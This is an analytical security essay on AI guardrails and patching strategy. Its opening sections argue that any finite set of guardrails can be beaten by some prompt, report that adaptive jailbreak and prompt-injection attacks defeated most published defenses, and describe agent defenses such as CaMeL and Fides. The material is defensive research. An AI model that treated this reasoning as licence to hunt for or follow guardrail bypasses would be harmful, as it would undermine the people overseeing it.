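Gödel showed that if the starting rules of a formal system are consistent, can be listed mechanically and are rich enough to express ordinary arithmetic, there is some statement that mathematicians can neither prove nor disprove from them. If they add that statement as a new rule, the enlarged system still meets these conditions and has an undecidable statement of its own. In Vassilev's version, guardrails take the place of the rules. A developer who blocks a newly found prompt still has a finite set of guardrails, so the result applies again and another prompt will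 get through.

Vassilev's result applies to systems that keep answering questions in ordinary language, which can hide the same intention in limitless ways. It can't cover every conceivable guardrail, because one that refused all prompts would be finite and unbeatable. Gödel's theorem has a similar limit, since some simple systems of rules are complete. Vassilev's proof also shows only that a successful prompt exists. It doesn't provide a method for finding one or imply that the search will be easy.

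However, experiments suggest that attackers can often find a new bypass with a manageable amount of effort. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They adapted their attacks to each defense instead of reusing a fixed list, and most of the defenses failed more than 90% of the time. Most had originally been reported to have failure rates close to zero. Testing a defense against a fixed list of attacks is the same error as checking a patch by replaying the reported exploit.

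Vassilev recommends that testers constantly look for new prompts that break the guardrails, that developers update the guardrails whenever testers find one, and that systems limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack gets through. The aim is to make attacks not worth carrying out. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* adds that companies are starting to run such tests automatically whenever they change a model or a prompt.

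The first two parts amount to patching indefinitely. That may be enough for a chatbot whose worst failure is an offensive answer. It looks weaker for an agent that can send money or read a company's files, because one successful attack may do serious harm and cheap AI agents make it less expensive to search for one. The third part does not depend on recognising hostile prompts, and the proof places no limit on it. Even a model that breaks its rules can't use a network connection that its environment doesn't provide.

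### Limiting an agent that has read untrusted text

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) states the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system around it should make it impossible for that text to trigger any action with serious consequences. Lockdown Mode applies this principle bluntly, removing most outward actions whether or not the agent has read anything suspicious. In CoreBreak, attackers forged tool calls without involving a model, which shows that the limits have to apply to the tools themselves.

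CaMeL is a more precise version, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One of them, Christoph Kern, had also worked on the type rules that reduced cross-site scripting at Google, and the two designs have a lot in common. CaMeL divides the work between two models:

1. The first model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that lists the steps, such as finding the notes of a meeting, taking an address from them and sending a document to that address.
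2. The second model reads untrusted material, such as the notes. It cannot use any tools and can only return a value that the program asked for.
3. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against a security policy. It can refuse to send a confidential document to an address that came from an untrusted file, or ask the user first.

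Hostile text in the notes might still make the second model return the wrong address, but the text cannot add a step to the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never saw it. The interpreter also avoids the weakness of n8n's filter because it supports only a small part of Python, and programs cannot use the rest.

The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in email, banking, travel and workplace chat that includes planted attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, while an undefended agent completed 84%. An earlier version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL. At 77%, CaMeL completes about one-twelfth fewer tasks than the undefended agent. It also used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task, a substantial expense for a busy service.

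Some tasks fail because the first model has to write its plan without seeing the data. It cannot plan well for a request like "do whatever this email asks", where the next step depends on text it is not allowed to read. An attacker would most like a user to make this kind of request, so some of these failures are unavoidable. The interpreter also asks the user for approval, and people who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them.

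The guarantee covers only what an agent does with its tools, so a malicious document could still cause a false summary. It also assumes that the user's request is honest and that someone has written good policies. The researchers also describe side channels, where a program's behaviour, such as how many times it repeats a step, leaks data. AgentCore's lookups leaked data in a comparable way, through an operation that its designers did not regard as sending anything.

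Fides, a Microsoft system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), tries to recover some of the lost tasks. It also labels data by trustworthiness and confidentiality, and applies a fixed policy to those labels to decide which tool calls are allowed. But the planning model can keep working after a tool returns untrusted text, because Fides hides the text until the model needs to read it. The stricter limits apply only after the model reads it. In the researchers' tests on AgentDojo, this widened the range of tasks an agent could complete securely.

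## Patch speed, redesign cost and the supply of remaining flaws

Sandboxes and data labels limit the harm from flaws that developers have not found yet. How much effort they deserve depends partly on how many such flaws remain. If a product contains a modest number and every fix reduces it, steady patching will eventually make the product safe. If the number is practically unlimited, or developers add flaws as fast as they remove them, patching closes only the routes people already know about. Researchers have disagreed for more than twenty years about which of these is the case.

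### Does finding flaws use them up?

The sceptical case comes from Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a paper first presented at a workshop in 2004. A researcher who reports a flaw sets off public attacks on everyone who is slow to install the fix. A researcher who keeps quiet takes the risk that a criminal will find the same flaw and use it in secret until it becomes public anyway. Let C_pub be the cost of the public attacks, C_priv the extra cost of the secret ones, and p the chance that a criminal finds the flaw. Reporting reduces the total harm only if

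p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as the public ones, p has to be above 80%.

That chance depends on how many flaws remain. Two people searching at random will seldom find the same flaw in a program with thousands, but they often will in a program with only a few. When there are only a few, new finds should also become rarer as the remaining flaws are found and fixed. Rescorla looked for such a decline in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and found no clear one. Grouping flaws by the year they first appeared in a product showed a clear decline for only one year out of four.

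On the most favourable reading of the data, half of the flaws would be found within about 2.5 to 3.5 years. Rescorla doubted that reporting them was worthwhile even then, because economists give harm several years away less weight than the same harm today. But Rescorla did not show that the rate of discovery was constant, only that a constant rate could not be ruled out. The argument also concerned whether to look for and publish routine flaws, so it gives operators no reason to leave a public flaw unfixed.

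Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, replied with better data on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. They traced each flaw through the code's history to the release that introduced it, whereas Rescorla had relied on a database that often listed only recent versions as affected. Over seven and a half years, people reported 140 flaws, 87 of which were already present in the first release studied. Reports of those old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that about two-thirds of the flaws in that first release had been found.

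Finding flaws reduced the supply of remaining ones, but slowly. The typical old flaw took at least 2.6 years to find. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had estimated a faster decline, but Ozment later added a note directing readers to the 2006 result, which showed a slower one.

Nobody recorded how hard people were looking for flaws, so part of the fall in reports could reflect fading interest. Ozment and Schechter also warn that a count of flaws misses some improvements. OpenBSD's developers had started placing data at random positions in memory, which made many flaws harder to exploit without removing them.

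*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser. Flaws per line of code generally fell in both as they aged. In new code the rate fluctuated without steadily improving, so the gains came from repairing old code rather than from developers making fewer mistakes.

### Old code and new code

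A much larger count covers the Linux kernel, whose developers often tag a fix with the change that introduced the bug. Pebblebed's *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* used these tags to date 125,183 bugs, though only about 28% of the kernel's fixes carry one. The average bug lasted 2.1 years, half lasted less than about eight months, and 13.5% lasted more than five years. Only 158 had a CVE, so most were not known security flaws.

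Pebblebed reports that developers found 69% of the bugs introduced in 2022 within a year, but none of those introduced in 2010. Testing tools have improved, but a rate of zero is hard to believe and probably means that few developers used the tag at the time. The ages of the bugs fixed in 2024 and 2025 are more reliable evidence. About 60% were less than two years old, and 6.5% were more than ten. After two decades of repairs, the kernel still had old bugs, and developers kept adding new ones, sometimes through the repairs themselves. A 2006 change that fixed one networking bug introduced another that lasted 19 years.

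AI tools have made the optimistic view more plausible. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single Firefox release, all found with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that the defects "are finite" and that defenders will soon be able to find them all. It says attackers have depended on flaws that only a skilled person could find, and that they lose this advantage when a machine can find the same flaws cheaply. It also cautions that AI-written code could become too complex for people to follow, in which case new flaws might appear faster than the tools find them.

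In *Approaching zero bugs?*, Stenberg (2026) proposed a way to test whether the tools are close to finding every flaw. If they are, newly reported flaws should soon be very young, because the old ones will be gone. Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer program included in thousands of other products. In April, neither the age of newly reported curl vulnerabilities nor the number of bug fixes had begun to fall, and Stenberg concluded that "we are not close".

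By October, Stenberg (2026) had announced 22 more vulnerabilities for the next release, including the first that the project had rated "high" since 2023. That would bring curl's total to about 237 security fixes, up from 180 before late April, with nearly a quarter of them made in under six months. This burst is compatible with both views. A better filter could be clearing out old flaws, after which the number will drop, or there could be many more flaws left than anyone thought. Stenberg's test should distinguish between the two within a year or so.

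Patching does most to reduce the supply of remaining flaws when code stays the same. In OpenBSD, 61% of the lines were unchanged after seven and a half years, and 62% of the flaws found were in that original code, so each repair had lasting value. AI platforms change much faster. The attack on Paperclip's import feature combined two features that were 16 days old, and developers were rewriting LiteLLM's login and logging code while STAR Labs was attacking it. Patching still has lasting value for older parts, such as Langflow's code validator, where one thorough repair would have removed the flaw permanently.

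More new code may not mean more flaws. Ozment and Schechter found no statistically significant link between the amount of new code in eight OpenBSD releases and the number of flaws it brought. What the new code did seemed to matter more, since the highest rate of flaws was in a release that added encryption and key-management software. New code in AI platforms often handles logins, keys and commands, which is a reason to expect more flaws from it than from the same amount of code elsewhere.

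### A sink with ten routes

Nobody knows how many flaws a whole operating system contains, but a single sink has a limited number of routes, and developers can at least try to count them. An example with invented numbers compares the three kinds of repair.

Suppose ten routes lead to code that runs commands on a platform's server, and the rule is that only an administrator may use it. Someone reports that one route lacks the check. Each of the other nine has a 20% chance of lacking it too. The developers could do one of three things:

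- Patch the reported route, which closes that route and no other.
- Carry out a root-cause fix, searching the other nine routes and closing 80% of the open ones.
- Move the check to the sink, where every request has to pass it. There is a 5% chance that they get this central check wrong, which would leave all ten routes open.

Over the following year they also add five new routes, each with the same 20% chance of lacking its own check.

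| | Patch | Root-cause fix | Central check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of open routes now | 1.8 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one is open now | 87% | 31% | 5% |
| Average number open a year later | 2.8 | 1.36 | 0.75 |
| Chance that at least one is open a year later | 96% | 77% | 5% |

At first, the root-cause fix leaves slightly fewer routes open on average than the central check, because a faulty central check fails everywhere at once. But an attacker needs only one route, so the chance that at least one is open matters more, and the central check makes that much less likely. It also keeps its advantage as the product grows, while a year of new features undoes much of the root-cause fix.

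These results depend on the assumed 20% chance that each of the other routes lacks its check. In an old, well-reviewed product that chance might be only 1%. The patch alone would then leave a 9% chance of an open route, and few teams would rebuild a product to get that down to 5%. The example also treats the routes as independent, although developers who forget a check once probably forget it in several places. If the average stayed the same, the open routes would then be concentrated in fewer products, and the 87% would be lower. Finally, the example assumes that the central check covers every route. PraisonAI's "chokepoint" missed two places, so it was a root-cause fix with gaps.

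### Adding the blast radius

Suppose an intruder who reaches the sink does 100 points of damage by taking every key and every customer's data. The same intruder does 5 points in a sandbox with few credentials. In the next table, attackers find any route that is open at the start, and in the last column the sandbox fails one time in ten.

| | No sandbox | Sandbox that always holds | Sandbox that fails one time in ten |
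|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 87 | 4.3 | 13 |
| Root-cause fix | 31 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Central check | 5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The ranking can reverse when only one option has a sandbox. The narrowest patch with a perfect sandbox (4.3 points) does slightly better than the central check without one (5 points), although attackers get in far more often. That advantage disappears once the sandbox fails about 1% of the time. Even a sandbox that fails 10% of the time makes a plain patch safer than a root-cause fix without a sandbox. Containment is often the better choice for a team that can make only one of these changes and doesn't trust its list of attack routes.

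Sandboxing works for sinks that run code. It prevents little when the sink reads customers' documents, because the program has to be able to open every document. In that case the access check matters most, as in Dify's cross-tenant flaws, unless each customer's sessions can reach only that customer's documents.

The ranking can also reverse if fewer operators install the redesign than the patch. Suppose 80% install a small patch but only half install the central check, because the redesign would break the others' workflows. Operators who do not upgrade stay exposed to the published route and suffer the full 100 points of damage. If attackers always find an open route, average damage is about 89 points with the patch and 53 with the central check. If they find one only a quarter of the time, the patch does better, with 37 points against 51. Average damage is equal when attackers find an open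 route about 45% of the time.

Developers can avoid most of this trade-off by releasing the patch immediately and the redesign later. If they can do only one, the choice depends on how easily outsiders find unreported routes. This ease of discovery is close to Rescorla's p, and it may be much higher now than in 2004.

### How fast attackers use a published fix

In April 2026, the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let customers of an online store pay nothing, and learned that ten other people had reported it in the previous six weeks. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes this case and an experiment in which Anand, with a language model's help, built a working exploit in 30 minutes from the published fixes for React, a widely used web framework. Experienced people used to need days for that kind of work.

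Flaws have also become harder to keep secret. A researcher agreed with Linux distributions to withhold a kernel flaw for five days while they prepared fixes. Other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it within hours, before any distribution had a patch ready.

A specialist chose these striking cases to make a point. Anand has more than ten years' experience, and the React test does not show how long a beginner would need. The security company VulnCheck keeps its own list of exploited vulnerabilities, which is larger than CISA's KEV catalogue. For a wider picture, this table uses the counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), grouped by how long after a CVE's publication the first known attack happened.

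| First known exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year later | 36% | 30% |

The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. That is a much smaller change than the drop from days to minutes in Anand's test. The share of flaws that attackers were using within a month barely moved, from 38% to 39%. Fewer attacks began before publication and more began soon after it, as one would expect if attackers were learning faster from advisories and patches, but six months of data can't settle whether they were. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) put the share exploited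 by publication day at 23.6% in 2024, so 2025 may simply have been an unusual year.

Flaws found with AI tools do not yet seem more dangerous than others. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws (1.3%), compared with 1.4% of all CVEs. Many of the 1,061 are probably recent, so attackers have had less time to exploit them.

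Google's figures look more alarming. The mean time to exploit a vulnerability fell from 63 days in 2018 to -1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the latest estimate at -7 days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch. These figures are compatible with VulnCheck's because a few flaws that attackers used for months before anyone noticed can make an average negative, while a median ignores how extreme they are. VulnCheck also includes many old flaws that attackers took up years later.

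None of these sources reports exploit times for AI platforms as a group. The Langflow attacks that began within 20 hours of an advisory fall at the faster end of the range.

Faster exploits make quick patching more valuable, because each day of delay after publication is more dangerous than it used to be. A redesign that takes three months can't be the first response to a flaw that attackers may be using tomorrow. Containment also becomes more valuable, because patches can come too late. In the first half of 2026, attacks on almost a quarter of the exploited flaws had begun by the day of publication. Even an operator who upgrades at once may be too late in such cases, and only limits that were already in place can help.

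Attackers can also study a patch for neighbouring routes, as STAR Labs did with LiteLLM, so the search for variants needs to come before the release or immediately after it. In Rescorla's terms, AI has probably raised the chance that someone else finds a flaw, which strengthens the case for finding and fixing it. It has also made it riskier to publish a fix that people are slow to install. Rescorla expected automatic updates to reduce that risk, and LiteLLM's private registry is another attempt to reduce it, but only for the organisations inside it.

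### What a redesign costs and who can carry it out

Some redesigns are impractical even for well-funded teams. Mozilla has been among the leaders in adopting Rust, but says it cannot stop everything to rewrite decades of C++ code, and Rust prevents only some classes of flaw. Smaller changes can still disrupt users, as LiteLLM's allowlist for monitoring data did.

The curl project is taking a gentler approach to removing two old features, the NTLM login method and the SMB file-sharing protocol. In April it turned both off by default, announced that it would remove them later, and asked anyone who objected to speak up. It has already dropped other features. Removing a feature closes every route through it, including those nobody has found, and the warning period gives users time to adapt.

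Patching also burdens whoever handles the reports. By April, curl was receiving security reports at about double the rate of 2025, and only about 15% or 16% of them described a confirmed vulnerability. Its maintainers stopped accepting reports for the whole of July to recover. Stenberg called the break possibly their best project decision in a long while, and wrote that vulnerability reports had been crowding out the rest of their work. For a volunteer project, deleting a risky feature may take less work over a few years than defending it. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* found that developers instead removed most flaws by adding new checks on input, and that half of the flaws had stayed unfixed for more than a year.

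An operator, an organisation that runs someone else's platform, has fewer options but can use them immediately. It can install the new version, keep management pages off the public internet, and give the platform a database account with narrow rights and a separate, capped key for each model provider. After a possible break-in, it can replace every key the platform held. In the ten-route example, only the upgrade reduces the number of open routes. The other steps limit who can reach the routes and what an intruder gets. An operator cannot add the ownership check that Dify's developers forgot, or move Langflow's code execution into a sandbox that the product does not support.

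Sometimes an operator can't apply an existing patch. A large US power company asked the curl project to update a copy of its library that a vulnerability scanner had found on a Windows machine. Stenberg had to refuse because another application had installed the file, and only whoever built the file could replace it safely. A different build would probably crash the application. The company could only identify the application and ask its maker for an update. Dify's users were in the same position while Dify shipped an outdated PDF reader.

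### Official advice

Government advice now reflects this division. CISA's patching deadlines apply to agencies that operate software, while its secure-by-design guidance, first published with partner agencies in April 2023, is for the companies that make it. CISA and its partners want manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security because a manufacturer can remove a problem once for everybody, while the customers now responsible often have the least time and expertise.

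The guidance favours measures that eliminate a whole class of flaw, such as memory-safe languages and database queries that keep commands separate from values. It also asks manufacturers to put security ahead of compatibility with older versions, even when that means removing a feature customers use. It says products should arrive with safe settings. Instead of a "hardening guide" that lists what customers must tighten, CISA suggests a "loosening guide" that explains the risk of relaxing each setting. Langflow, by contrast, had automatic login on by default for years.

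In January 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a method for sorting vulnerabilities into "forgivable" and "unforgivable" ones by how easily the developers could have prevented them. It builds on a 2007 paper by Steve Christey of MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE system. The method scores known preventive measures for cost, required knowledge and technical feasibility, and a flaw that was easy to prevent counts as unforgivable. The NCSC wants vendors to stop producing such flaws, and wants the makers of operating systems and development frameworks to make more preventive measures easy to apply.

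The "unforgivable" label is easiest to apply when one simple measure prevents the whole class of flaw, as parameterised queries do for SQL injection. It is harder to apply to a missing ownership check. Each omission looks unforgivable because a few lines of code would have prevented it, but few teams remember to add the check to every one of hundreds of endpoints. By the NCSC's reasoning, the developer who forgot the check deserves less blame than the decision to rely on each developer to add it when a database rule or a shared function could enforce it.
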